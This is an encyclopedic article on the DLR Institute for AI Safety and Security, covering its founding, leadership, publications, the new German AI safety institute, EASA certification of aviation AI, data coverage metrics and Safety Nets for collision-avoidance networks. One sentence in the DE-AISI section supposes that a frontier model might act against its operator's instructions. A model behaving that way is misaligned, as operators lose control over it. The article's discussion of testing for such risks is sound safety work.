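# The DLR Institute for AI Safety and Security in Ulm and Sankt Augustin

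## What the institute is, who leads it and where it stands in German public research

The Institute for AI Safety and Security is part of the German Aerospace Center (DLR, short for Deutsches Zentrum für Luft- und Raumfahrt). It has sites in Ulm, in southern Germany, and Sankt Augustin, near Bonn. Its researchers work on artificial intelligence for aircraft, road vehicles, trains, ships and energy supply, where an error can injure people or cut off an essential service. They develop methods to build these AI systems, test them and protect them from attack, and they look for ways to prove to an authority that a system is fit for use.

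The proof is hard to provide for a neural network, the kind of AI behind most modern image recognition. Aviation authorities have long experience with software that engineers write line by line from a list of requirements, and an inspector can trace each line back to its requirement. A neural network gets its behaviour from training data instead. It contains a very large set of numbers, and no inspector can tell from them what the network will do with an image it has never processed.

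### Safety and security

The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so the institute's German name, Institut für KI-Sicherheit, does not specify which is meant. DLR first announced the institute in English in 2020 as the Institute of Artificial Intelligence Security; its present English name includes both words. Safety is freedom from harm caused by a system's own errors or failures in operation, and security is the protection of a system and its data against deliberate attack. The institute's web page, DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*, makes the same distinction.

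If the camera system of an automated car misses a pedestrian because low sun washes out the image, that is a safety failure. Someone who sticks a pattern on a stop sign so that the car reads it as a speed limit causes a security failure, although the damage may be the same. Engineers need different evidence in each case. Low sun, rain and dirt on the lens occur with some frequency, and an engineer can list them and test for them. An attacker looks for an input that is not on the list, so its rarity in ordinary traffic offers little protection.

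Safety and security work can also interfere with each other. If engineers retrain a network to resist a new attack, their earlier safety tests are no longer strong evidence that it is safe. This is the practical reason for studying both in one institute, and DLR presents their joint treatment as the institute's unique selling point.

### DLR and the founding of the institute

DLR does research in aeronautics, space, energy, transport and security. It is legally a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*), not a government department, but it is funded largely with public money. It belongs to the Helmholtz Association, the umbrella organisation of Germany's large national research centres. The federal government pays about nine tenths of these centres' basic funding, and the states where they are located pay the rest. The centres also compete for project money from ministries, the European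 Union and industry.

The DLR Senate, the association's supervisory body, decided on 3 December 2020 to establish the institute. The decision was subject to a ruling by the federal parliament, presumably because a new institute needs federal money every year. In DLR's announcement, Anke Kaysser-Pyzalla, who chairs its Executive Board, explained the plan by saying that the use of AI in aeronautics and transport will largely depend on reliable proof that it meets the required level of security. The federal government's AI strategy also mentions expanding this research at DLR.

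Accounts date the institute's founding to either 2020 or 2021, depending on which event they count from. The Senate made its decision in 2020. Schab (2026), *Frank Köster appointed Professor of AI Safety and Security*, a notice from Ruhr University Bochum, uses that year and lists Köster as founding director from 2020 on. Accounts that give 2021 most likely count from the first year of actual work. The institute officially opened on 22 November 2022. DLR's notice of that day, *Research for reliable and secure artificial intelligence* (2022), puts its establishment "almost two years" earlier, which points to the Senate's decision or the weeks just after it.

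The institute took over and combined AI work already under way elsewhere in DLR. Its researchers can use data that few university groups could collect, for instance from Earth observation or from the Test Bed Lower Saxony, a DLR facility for testing automated driving. They can also consult colleagues who have taken aircraft and space systems through certification, an authority's formal finding that a product meets the safety rules for its use.

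### Two sites and four departments

When the institute opened, DLR assigned safety to Ulm, with up to 75 planned staff, and security to Sankt Augustin, with 45. The planned total was therefore at most 120. The institute's web page does not list its current headcount or budget.

The Ulm researchers develop evaluation and test methods, for example for the sensing that automated driving depends on. They also study how people can work with largely automated systems that keep learning. At the opening, they demonstrated this kind of interaction with a robot that dodged obstacles in front of the stage. They also investigate whether quantum computers could run machine learning. This research fits the institute's surroundings, as DLR's Institute of Quantum Technologies is nearby, and Baden-Württemberg's economics minister, Nicole Hoffmeister-Kraut, described the new institute as a pillar of the state's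 strategy for bringing both AI and quantum computing into industry.

The researchers in Sankt Augustin work mainly on how to let someone use sensitive data without handing it over. For example, a car maker may want to learn from journeys that other companies have recorded, and those companies may allow only one kind of use. The researchers look for technical ways to enforce such terms and protect personal data. They also study how to trace an AI system's decision afterwards. From the start, the institute coordinated Gaia-X 4 Future Mobility, a family of projects on sharing traffic data.

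Four scientific departments divide up the work, and a fifth unit, Business Development and Strategy, looks after social acceptance and the transfer of results to industry. DLR describes the four as follows:

- **AI Engineering** works on making AI more resilient and cheaper to use, and on cooperation between people and AI.
- **Algorithms & Hybrid Solutions** develops safe and secure AI methods themselves.
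- **Safety-critical Data Infrastructure** deals with secure data exchange and with robust applications in industry and research.
- **Execution Environments & Innovative Computing Methods** protects the whole system on which an AI program runs, hardware included.

One of the questions that DLR sets for the institute is under what conditions an authority can approve an AI system that receives updates while in use. Current practice has no good answer. An approval normally applies to one fixed version of a product, but a system that keeps learning keeps changing. Either the authority repeats its check after every change, which is slow and expensive, or somebody shows in advance that no permitted change can break the properties that the authority checked.

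### Leadership

Frank Köster, the founding director, is a computer scientist who has long worked in transport research. He studied at the University of Oldenburg, where he took his doctorate in 2001 with a thesis on finding patterns in simulation data. In 2007 he moved to DLR's Institute of Transportation Systems, where he led the automotive department from 2009 to 2015 and then held posts in business development. The institute's early work on automated driving fits that background. In December 2025 he became Professor of AI Safety and Security at Ruhr University Bochum. This is a joint appointment under the Jülich model, in which a university appoints a professor and then releases them to work at a research centre. Köster was still the institute's director when Schab reported the appointment on 3 February 2026.

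By December 2026 the institute's web page named Michael Felderer as acting director, so the leadership changed between February and December of that year. The page gives no date or reason for the change. Köster's move to Bochum does not explain it, because the joint appointment was designed to let him hold both posts.

Felderer was already director of DLR's Institute of Software Technology. According to DLR's *New director for the Institute of Software Technology, Professor Dr. Michael Felderer* (2023), he took over that institute on 1 January 2023, when it had around 140 employees at seven sites, together with a chair at the University of Cologne. He had previously held professorships in software engineering at Innsbruck and at Blekinge in Sweden, and had been managing director of a consulting company. He specialises in the automated testing of software, including its certification, so he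 knows the subject. In an interview at the time, he said that automated methods for analysing safety and security together were still in their infancy. DLR had decided two years earlier to build an institute around that combination, and his comment suggests that much of what was meant to distinguish the institute was still an aim.

### What the researchers publish

DLR's *Einträge mit Themengebiet "Institut für KI-Sicherheit"*, the institute's publication list in DLR's online library, is a better guide to what its staff work on than a mission statement. On 10 April 2026 it had 204 entries, the earliest from 2021.

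About two dozen of them concern AI in aviation, mostly collision avoidance, air traffic control and the evidence that future certification would need. Others deal with automated driving, data exchange between companies, and federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model while each keeps its own data. A handful describe attacks, including one on traffic sign recognition and one on speech recognition for maritime radio. There is also legal work, including a book on the new European product liability rules.

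Much of the list covers other subjects. More than twenty titles contain the word "quantum", ranging from machine learning on quantum computers to pure mathematical physics. Around twenty more are about reservoir computing, a method for predicting chaotic systems in which a fixed network transforms the input and only the last layer is trained. Ten are about hyperuniformity, a hidden kind of order in materials that look disordered. These three subjects make up roughly a quarter of the list. The list also includes a study of how *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria stick to surfaces and one on how often a certain class of hot stars has companions.

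Some of this research has uses close to the institute's purpose. One paper applies reservoir computing to predicting tipping points, when a complex system abruptly changes its behaviour. Such predictions would be useful to power grid operators. Other papers apply the same family of methods to household energy demand and food security. The work on bacteria and stars is harder to connect to that purpose. It is probably there because DLR built the institute from groups and people who already had research programmes and continued them.

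Counting titles exaggerates the effect. The list includes talks, theses and software alongside journal articles, and a conference talk counts as much as a paper that took two years. The work on "minimal" reservoir computing, for example, appears once as a journal article and three more times as talks. The list doesn't measure staff time or money. Still, a good many of the 204 entries are about physics rather than making AI safe.

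The list contains hardly any work on the alignment of large language models, meaning the effort to make systems like ChatGPT or Claude act as their developers and users intend. Judging by titles, the only such entry is Julian Vogt's 2024 master's thesis on aligning these models while they run rather than during training. A 2025 paper on air traffic control also has "alignment" in its title, but it uses a language model as an interface between human controllers and a tool that resolves conflicts between flight paths. Several other entries use language models to search documents or organise data. The institute uses "AI safety" to mean whether a particular component will do its job without hurting anyone, whereas most people who follow AI in 2026 use it to mean whether developers can control the most capable general models.

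### A neighbour in Munich

The closest comparison in German public research is probably the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Munich. It also works on safe AI for automated driving and industry, and has its own quantum computing programme. The two institutes differ mainly in their parent organisations. The Fraunhofer Society gets only about a third of its research budget as basic funding and has to earn the rest through company contracts and publicly funded projects, so its institutes tend to work on problems that customers have now. DLR's larger share of basic funding leaves more room for long projects. DLR also operates research aircraft and test facilities, which matters if the aim is to certify aircraft systems.

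### The government's own AI safety institute

In 2026 the German government created the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI), whose name is almost the same as the DLR institute's. The two have separate origins and do different work. The press calls DE-AISI the *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, which is the DLR institute's German name with its parts in a different order.

The National Security Council, a cabinet committee under the Chancellor set up in August 2025, decided on 8 June 2026 to establish DE-AISI. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, trace the decision to a declaration at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where Germany promised to support such institutes. DE-AISI is patterned on the British AI Security Institute, which tests new AI models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before their release. It therefore focuses on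 frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day.

The Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut has almost no staff structure of its own so far. In its first phase, it relies on a core drawn from two existing authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority, covers the security of advanced models, and the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) covers their safety. A ministry spokesperson reportedly said in early August that this core was already working. The formal announcement followed on 31 August, when dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) reported a start in Berlin without a photo call. The legal form, the limits of the mandate and the location of a planned second phase are still open.

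The words "safety" and "security" appear in both names, but the tests behind them have little in common. A DLR engineer who examines a collision avoidance system knows what the system is for, can write down the right answer for each situation, and must show that the system gives that answer everywhere it should. A tester of a frontier model has no such list of right answers. The model can do thousands of things, and the tester wants to know whether any of them would help a criminal break into a bank's computers or build a weapon, or whether the model might act against its operator's instructions. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, would confine the new institute to these dangers and keep it out of consumer protection and ethics. Bitkom proposed at least 100 million euros for the first two years. Wählisch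 (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, contrasts Bitkom's proposal with a broader plan by researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), who would include privacy, human oversight and the use of AI in workplaces and hospitals.

Neither institute can approve or ban anything. DLR cannot because it is a research organisation, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) handles aircraft certification in Europe. DE-AISI lacks these powers by deliberate choice, which is slightly awkward because both authorities at its core are regulators. The BSI has enforcement powers in information security. Under the German rules for applying the EU's AI Act, the Bundesnetzagentur coordinates supervision and itself monitors previously unregulated product sectors (Bundesnetzagentur 2026). Pralle and colleagues note that a company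 may hesitate to show DE-AISI an unreleased model if it fears that the Bundesnetzagentur will use what it learns to ask the European Commission for enforcement. They suggest that DE-AISI share only general findings with the two authorities, and nothing specific to one developer.

DLR has no role in DE-AISI as Pralle and colleagues describe it, and Bitkom does not propose one. CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* lists the people behind an earlier concept for such a body, who work at DFKI, the universities of Oxford and Freiburg, and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, which belongs to the same association as DLR. The government also chose the head of DFKI as Germany's representative for the international scientific report on AI safety. DLR could still cooperate with DE-AISI later, and the Sankt Augustin group's work on attacks would be the natural place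 to start. The institute has little to offer on frontier models, where its work consists of a single master's thesis.

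## Showing that data cover the conditions an AI system will meet

Aircraft manufacturers normally develop software in a V-shaped process. On the left arm, engineers split the requirements for the aircraft into requirements for each system and then for each program, and at the bottom they write the code. On the right arm, they test the code, the systems and finally the aircraft, each against the requirements on the same level. They also measure which parts of the code their tests have run, because a line that no test has run may contain an undetected error.

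A neural network passes that last check almost at once, because its program performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input. A single test runs most of the code and tells the engineer very little about the next input. Any errors are in the numbers that the network learned from its training data. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists DO-178, the usual standard for aircraft software, among those that are insufficient for this reason. Engineers also have to examine the data and show that they include the situations the network will meet, in sensible proportions. Much of the institute's aviation work is about how to show this.

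### EASA's process and the state of the rules

EASA addresses this with learning assurance, the documented evidence that developers trained and checked a machine-learning component well enough for its task. EASA organizes this work as a W-shaped process, which runs alongside the V-shaped process for ordinary software. In the first half of the W, developers write requirements for the AI component, collect and prepare data, choose a network and a training procedure, train the network and verify the result. If the network fails verification, they go back to the data or the training. In the second half, they install the trained network on its target computer, test it again there and check it against the original requirements.

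In *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2025) point out gaps in the process. It covers only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer, and it ends before the system enters service. They also cite other researchers, who object that developers can check some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot check others at all.

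EASA has not yet finished turning the process into rules. Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, dates the second issue of EASA's guidance to 6 March 2024 and lists a third issue for the period up to 2027. The second issue covers AI that assists people (level 1) and AI that works with them (level 2), but not autonomous systems (level 3). EASA published its first formal rulemaking proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. The trade site Unmanned Airspace reported a three-month consultation and a plan for a second proposal in 2026, which would apply the general framework to the separate branches of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that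 EASA was still moving toward these branch-specific requirements in September 2026.

A manufacturer therefore has guidance and proposals to work from, but no settled process for getting a certificate. The guidance requires developers to show that their data are complete and representative, but it does not specify how to measure either property. The institute's researchers are trying to develop methods for doing so.

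### Two small systems as test cases

The institute's researchers test most of their methods on collision avoidance. ACAS X, the new generation of equipment that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft, looks up its advice in a large precomputed table. The table is hard to store on the certified computers that aircraft carry today. A neural network can compress it into much less memory, but the network gives some wrong answers. HCAS and VCAS are simplified open-source systems that work this way, and the institute's pyCASX software connects both to a flight simulator.

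HCAS advises on turns. It has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. Its five possible advisories are a weak or strong left turn, a weak or strong right turn, and "clear of conflict", meaning the pilot need not turn. VCAS has five inputs: the difference in altitude, the climb or descent rates of both aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory. In the institute's simulations, its advisories are a normal or strong climb, a normal or strong descent, and "clear of conflict".

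These make good test cases because a wrong answer could kill people and every input is a number with clear limits. The original table also supplies a right answer to compare with, which the institute uses in its Safety Nets, where a lookup table corrects the network's errors. But a camera image contains millions of pixel values, and nobody can write down a sensible range for each, so a method that works for seven numbers may be of little use for images.

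### From intended use to a list of conditions

Werner and colleagues take pyCASX through five steps. The first is a concept of operations, which describes who will use the system and for what. The users are pilots, who get a last-resort instruction and must judge whether they can follow it safely. The second step is the operational domain, the conditions in which the whole system has to work. For pyCASX, it covers altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, requires both aircraft to broadcast their position by radio, and excludes bad weather. In the third step, the developers split the system into functions and mark the ones that use AI. Only the function that chooses an advisory uses AI, so the usual standards still apply to the sensors and the cockpit display.

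The fourth step is to define the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the AI is meant to work safely. The car industry uses "ODD" for the conditions of the whole driving system, but EASA calls those the operational domain and uses "ODD" only for the AI component. The component's ODD may be narrower than the system's operational domain. It may also be wider, because training data from outside the domain can improve a network's behaviour near the domain's limits.

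VCAS is an example of how the two differ. It needs only the difference between the two aircraft's altitudes. Two aircraft that each move vertically towards the other at 5,000 feet per minute cover 10,000 feet in 60 seconds, the longest warning time in this ODD. The ODD therefore extends to 10,000 feet above and below the aircraft. In the fifth step, the developers choose the network's inputs and design based on the finished ODD and the other requirements.

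This takes more work than listing ranges, but the detail is useful. An earlier ODD for the same kind of system, from the EASA research project MLEAP, has only six ranges. It does not specify the type of aircraft, so a developer could fill the data set with helicopter data and still meet every stated condition. Werner and colleagues restrict their ODD to aeroplanes and add how fast the aircraft must be able to turn or climb, since the best advisory depends on these rates.

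Some entries in the table are placeholders. Werner and colleagues set both the pilot's reaction time and the satellite navigation error to zero. The table also can't express conditions that depend on each other, such as a speed limit that applies only under certain flight rules. The column for how often each value should occur is empty, except where a value never changes, and they leave it to be filled in once developers have collected the data.

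The 2025 framework also covers what happens after certification. Christensen and colleagues borrow a cycle from software development, in which developers release a product, monitor it in use and apply what they learn to the next version. Monitoring includes checking whether the aircraft has left its ODD, a problem the institute also studies for road vehicles. They recommend freezing the network in flight, so that it learns only on the ground. For a system as critical as collision avoidance, developers would repeat the cycle many times in a simulator before applying for a certificate, and each new version in service would again need extensive certification work. This is a workable way to approve AI that receives updates, but it does not by itself make approval cheaper. Christensen and colleagues concede that nobody has yet settled how the cycle fits into aviation's certification process.

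### Measuring whether the data are representative

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) split coverage into two properties in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*. Data are representative if each value occurs about as often as it should, and complete if all relevant combinations of values occur. They check representativeness first, because fixing it means adding data, which would invalidate any earlier count of combinations.

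The developer first needs a target distribution for each parameter, which states how often each value should occur. Real flight data are the preferred source. If there are none, the developer uses a trusted simulation, then a physical argument, then expert judgement or an existing standard. If none of these is available, the developer flags the parameter for further work. In every case, the developer records the source and the reasoning so that an authority can challenge them.

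The next task is to compare the data with the target. Stefani and colleagues divide each parameter's range into intervals, called bins, and consider three measures. The first is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where P is the target share of a bin and Q the observed share:

D = Σ P · ln(P / Q)

The measure is zero if the two distributions match, and it grows quickly when bins that should contain data under the target distribution have hardly any. An empty bin would make it infinite, so they give empty bins a share of one in a million. They rate a value below 0.05 as excellent, below 0.15 as good, below 0.30 as moderate and below 0.50 as poor. A value of 0.50 or more is a fail.

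The second measure is the chi-squared test, which EASA's guidance names as a suitable method. With n samples in total and O of them in a given bin, it is:

χ² = Σ (O − n·P)² / (n·P)

If the result exceeds a limit that matching data would exceed only 5% of the time, the data fail. The third measure, Cramér's V, removes the effect of the sample size:

V = √(χ² / n)

Here a value below 0.10 is excellent and 0.40 or more is a fail.

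An invented example shows why the sample size matters. Suppose a parameter has four bins, the target is 25% in each, and the data have 26, 25, 25 and 24%. Most engineers would be very happy with that match. The two middle bins add nothing to the divergence, and the outer ones add −0.0098 and +0.0102, so D is about 0.0004. V is 0.028. Both values are excellent, and neither changes with the sample size. Chi-squared, however, is 0.0008 times n. With 1,000 samples it is 0.8, far below the limit of 7.8 for four bins, but it crosses that limit near 9,800 samples. With 1.97 million, the number of rows in the institute's simulation data, it would be about 1,576, and the data would fail at about 200 times the limit.

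If the samples were independent, a difference of one percentage point in a data set this large would almost certainly be real, but it is too small to matter to an engineer. Many rows come from the same simulated flight, so they are not independent, which makes the chi-squared test even less suitable. In the institute's data, the test rejected even the time to closest approach in VCAS, which follows its target almost perfectly. Stefani and colleagues therefore drop the test for large data sets and keep the other two measures. This usefully corrects EASA's guidance and is probably the most solid result in the paper.

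### What the collision avoidance data showed

The data came from earlier simulations of near-collisions, which nobody had designed for coverage. Stefani and colleagues had no real flight data for the targets, so they relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They left out the previous advisory and two inputs that stayed constant in the simulations, leaving three parameters for VCAS and five for HCAS. The ODD ranges are also narrower than those of Werner and colleagues. Stefani and colleagues used 20 bins for the intruder's speed and 100 for each of the other parameters.

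| System | Parameter | ODD range | Target | Bins with data | Divergence | Published V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Relative altitude | ±2,800 ft | Normal | 89.65% | 1.0382 | 0.1682 |
| VCAS | Own vertical rate | ±3,200 ft/min | Normal | 64.35% | 1.5507 | 0.2357 |
| VCAS | Time to closest approach | 0–40 s | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| HCAS | Distance to intruder | 0–56,000 ft | Uniform | 100% | 0.0236 | 0.0212 |
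| HCAS | Bearing | ±180° | Uniform | 99.41% | 1.1164 | 0.2782 |
| HCAS | Relative heading | ±180° | Uniform | 95.29% | 1.1599 | 0.5563 |
| HCAS | Intruder speed | 845–868 ft/s | Uniform | 100% | 0.0444 | 0.0202 |
| HCAS | Time to closest approach | 0–55 s | Uniform | 100% | 0.0019 | 0.0060 |

A parameter passes if it has at least one sample in every bin and an acceptable score, such as "good" or better, on both remaining measures. Four of the eight pass. Two of those are the time to closest approach, which was almost certain to pass because it decreases steadily, so sampling it at regular intervals gives a uniform distribution.

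Relative altitude fails even though the data reach almost 90% of the bins, because most samples lie within 500 feet of zero while the target spreads them much more widely. A simple count of filled bins would have missed this. But near-collisions do happen at similar altitudes, and Stefani and colleagues accept that their broad target partly explains the failure. The uniform target for bearing looks doubtful for a similar reason. Both aircraft fly at almost the same speed in these simulations, so an intruder can hardly catch up from behind. A "fail" alone therefore doesn't show whether the data are poor or the target was a bad guess.

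The published values of V also call for caution because they may not follow the printed formula. For small deviations, the divergence should be roughly half of V squared, as it is in the four-bin example. The distance to the intruder has a divergence of 0.0236, so its V should be about 0.2, but the published figure is a tenth of that. The paper's discussion section describes V as χ² normalised by both the sample size and the degrees of freedom, of which there are 99 for 100 bins. The printed formula does not divide by the degrees of freedom. Doing so would make V about ten times smaller, which probably explains the discrepancy.

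If that is what happened, the printed formula gives 0.21 for the distance, which is moderate rather than excellent, so the parameter no longer passes. Relative altitude, own vertical rate and bearing come out between 1.7 and 2.8, far into the failing range, so V and the divergence no longer disagree on them. Stefani and colleagues attribute the milder V ratings they reported for these three to empty bins, which inflate the divergence. This is unconvincing for bearing, where one empty bin in a hundred adds only about 0.09 to a divergence of 1.12.

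The researchers chose the thresholds themselves, and EASA has set none. They adapted the scale for V from a statistics textbook for the behavioural sciences, so it has no connection to the risk of a collision. They say each parameter needs limits that reflect its importance for safety before the method can support a certification argument. The first condition is also lenient, since one sample among nearly two million is enough to fill a bin.

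### Combinations of conditions

The checks described so far each cover one parameter at a time. A data set could pass them with the right mix of distances and the right mix of bearings and still contain no intruder close by on the left. The completeness step is meant to find such gaps, but Stefani and colleagues only outline it. They refer to a companion paper by the same five researchers, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), which criticises an earlier sampling method because it achieves coverage only on average, while EASA's wording implies an exhaustive guarantee.

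Checking every combination of bins quickly becomes impractical. With the bins used for HCAS, the five parameters have two billion combinations, a thousand times the number of rows in the data. In its guidance, EASA anticipates a check of pairs instead. Each pair of bins from two different parameters has to occur at least once, and HCAS has 68,000 such pairs. Since every row contains ten of them, the existing data could in principle be enough. But a collision course depends on distance, bearing, heading and speed together, and a data set can include every pair while missing a dangerous combination of three or four.

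Some combinations of parameter values are also physically impossible, and a list of separate ranges can't exclude them. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by deriving the ODD from recorded data. They surround each recorded situation with a zone of influence that fades with distance. A new situation belongs to the ODD if the combined influence at that point is strong enough. If the influence is too strong at a situation known to lie outside the ODD, the method shrinks the zones responsible. The resulting ODD can have any shape, so it can reflect relationships between parameters that no expert wrote down.

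Deriving the ODD from data would suit systems whose conditions are too complicated to list, such as those that depend on the weather. It is less help in proving coverage, because data will always cover an ODD drawn around them, and a situation missing from the recordings will also be missing from the ODD. If the aircraft met such a situation, a monitor could at least warn the crew that it was outside the ODD. It is also unclear whether EASA would accept an ODD derived this way. Werner and colleagues found the guidance ambiguous on this point and assumed that developers must derive the ODD from the system's requirements.

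## Guaranteeing a neural network's output in aircraft collision avoidance

A neural network can give wrong answers even if its training data cover every condition it will meet. In collision avoidance, the institute's Safety Nets correct these errors using a stored list. The table of advisories is finite, so a developer can find every error by running the network on every entry.

### A table too large for the aircraft

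ACAS X is the planned successor to TCAS II, the collision avoidance equipment on large passenger aircraft. One version, ACAS Xa, gives pilots instructions to climb or descend. Another, ACAS Xu, is designed for drones and also gives instructions to turn. VCAS and HCAS are modelled on early prototypes of ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu, respectively.

*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes how the table is made. The developers model an encounter as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each aircraft's next movements under each possible advisory. An optimisation then scores every advisory in every listed situation. Its first priority is to prevent a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and its second is to spare pilots unnecessary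 advisories. In flight, the equipment chooses an advisory by interpolating between the scores for the listed situations closest to the current one.

The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that the horizontal table for ACAS Xu still exceeds 2 GB after being reduced by a factor of about 180, and that an aircraft would need at least 4 GiB of memory to run the system. The latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have 512 MB of memory.

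Neural networks can close this gap. Pagetti (2023), who works on certifying AI at the Toulouse research institute ANITI, reports a reduction in memory from 4 GB to 3 MB for ACAS Xu. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) also mentions a reduction by a factor of 1,000, with performance in simulation comparable to the table's. But a network that performs well on average can still give a wrong advisory in some situations, which can turn the aircraft towards the intruder.

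### How a Safety Net works

A developer builds and uses a Safety Net in four steps:

1. Train the network on the whole table. Developers normally hold back some data to test whether a network copes with new examples. Here the task is to compress a known table, so they hold nothing back and welcome memorisation.
2. Run the network on every grid point, meaning every listed combination of input values, and compare its advisory with the table's.
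3. Store each grid point where the two disagree, together with the table's advisory, in a small lookup table of exceptions.
4. In flight, round the current situation to the nearest grid point and search the exceptions first. If the grid point is there, issue the stored advisory. Otherwise run the network.

The search has to come first because nothing in the network's output reveals that it is wrong.

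In an invented example, a table has 1,000,000 grid points with five four-byte scores each, so it takes 20 MB. A network of 0.04 MB gives the right advisory at 97% of the points, which leaves 30,000 exceptions. Each exception takes nine bytes, eight to identify the grid point and one for the advisory, so the exceptions take 0.27 MB and the whole Safety Net takes about 0.31 MB. If the network were right at 99% of the points, the total would fall to 0.13 MB.

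Each percentage point of accuracy saves 0.09 MB of memory, so doubling the size of the network is worthwhile only if it removes at least 0.44 percentage points of error. Even if the network were wrong everywhere, the system would still give the correct advice at the grid points, but it would need about 9 MB to do so.

Part of the saving, however, would be possible without a network, because the original table stores five scores per grid point and the Safety Net has to reproduce only the best advisory. A plain list of advisories in a fixed order, at one byte each, would take 1 MB.

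### From Toulouse to the institute

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) introduced the idea in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*. They divided the range of situations into boxes whose corners were neighbouring grid points in the table. For each box, they used formal verification tools to try to prove that the network could give only advisories consistent with the table. Where the proof failed, they stored the table's entries for that box. The method also covers values between grid points, but they applied it only to aircraft with no vertical separation, each flying at one fixed speed, which left 304,000 boxes to check.

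The institute followed in 2024 with *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation* (Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues), which presents a Safety Net for an open-source version of ACAS X, a general data format for the exceptions and a viewer that maps a network's decisions in two dimensions. The paper won a conference award, and DLR's *Award for innovation* (2024) described it as an open-source implementation offering "100% reliability". But in the 2026 study, the institute's researchers list it among earlier work that others could not replicate because implementation details were missing, and they call their new release the first public implementation for HCAS and VCAS.

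### The 2026 comparison

In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues published a systematic search for the network design that makes the whole Safety Net smallest. HCAS has about 2.15 million grid points, divided among 40 networks, one for each combination of eight warning times and five previous advisories. VCAS has about 36.5 million, divided among nine networks. (This version of VCAS has nine possible advisories, more than the institute's simulations used.)

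They tried networks with 2, 3, 5 and 7 hidden layers (the layers between input and output) and 25 to 200 nodes per layer. They also compared three activation functions, which determine how a node responds to its input. ReLU sets negative values to zero, LeakyReLU lets a small part of them through, and GELU follows a smooth curve. They compared two encodings of the answer as well. A network can learn either the scores of all advisories or only which advisory is best, using one-hot encoding, which assigns a one to that advisory and zeros to the rest. They trained each combination five times.

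The best designs had 3 to 5 hidden layers of about 50 to 100 nodes and used one-hot encoding. Larger networks improved the median little or not at all and varied more between training runs. One-hot encoding cut the median share of exceptions at least tenfold, particularly in small networks. A plausible reason is that two advisories often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error in either can reverse their order. Damour and colleagues had found the opposite, but they had tried one-hot targets on only one design, a wide network intended for learning scores.

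ReLU did best, although earlier research on other tasks favours LeakyReLU. Christensen and colleagues suggest that ReLU suits a table in which the advice changes abruptly from one region to the next. They did not test this explanation separately.

The final Safety Nets use three hidden layers of 100 nodes for HCAS and five for VCAS. Training on one workstation took 77 hours for HCAS and 269 hours for VCAS.

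| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored exceptions | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Whole Safety Net | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Mean time per advisory, processor only | 20.2 µs | 46.4 µs |

Speed is unlikely to be a problem. ACAS X updates its advice once a second, and that interval is more than 20,000 times the average time either system needs on a fast desktop processor. An aircraft manufacturer would need to know the worst-case time on a flight computer, but the margin is large.

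In the comparison of designs, the median share of exceptions was ten to a hundred times lower for VCAS than for HCAS, but in the final systems the VCAS networks are wrong about six times as often on average as the HCAS networks. Both accuracy figures can be true if a few of the nine VCAS networks are far worse than the others. Christensen and colleagues expect a separate search for each network to help most with VCAS. If a few bad networks are the cause, fixing them could remove much of the 221 MiB.

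### How much memory the network saves

Christensen and colleagues measure the reduction against the 4 GiB that ACAS X needs, which gives a factor of about 860 for HCAS and about 18 for VCAS. Both Safety Nets would fit into 512 MB.

This comparison overstates the method's memory savings, because HCAS and VCAS have much smaller tables than ACAS X. At four bytes per score, the full HCAS table would take about 41 MiB and the VCAS table about 1,250 MiB. The Safety Nets are roughly nine times smaller than the full table for HCAS and six times smaller for VCAS.

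A plain list of advisories would be smaller still, and a program that rounds to the nearest grid point would get exactly the same answers from it, so these two test systems don't need neural networks. At one byte per grid point, the list would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS. In HCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list, because each one stores about 21,000 four-byte numbers to reproduce 53,792 one-byte answers.

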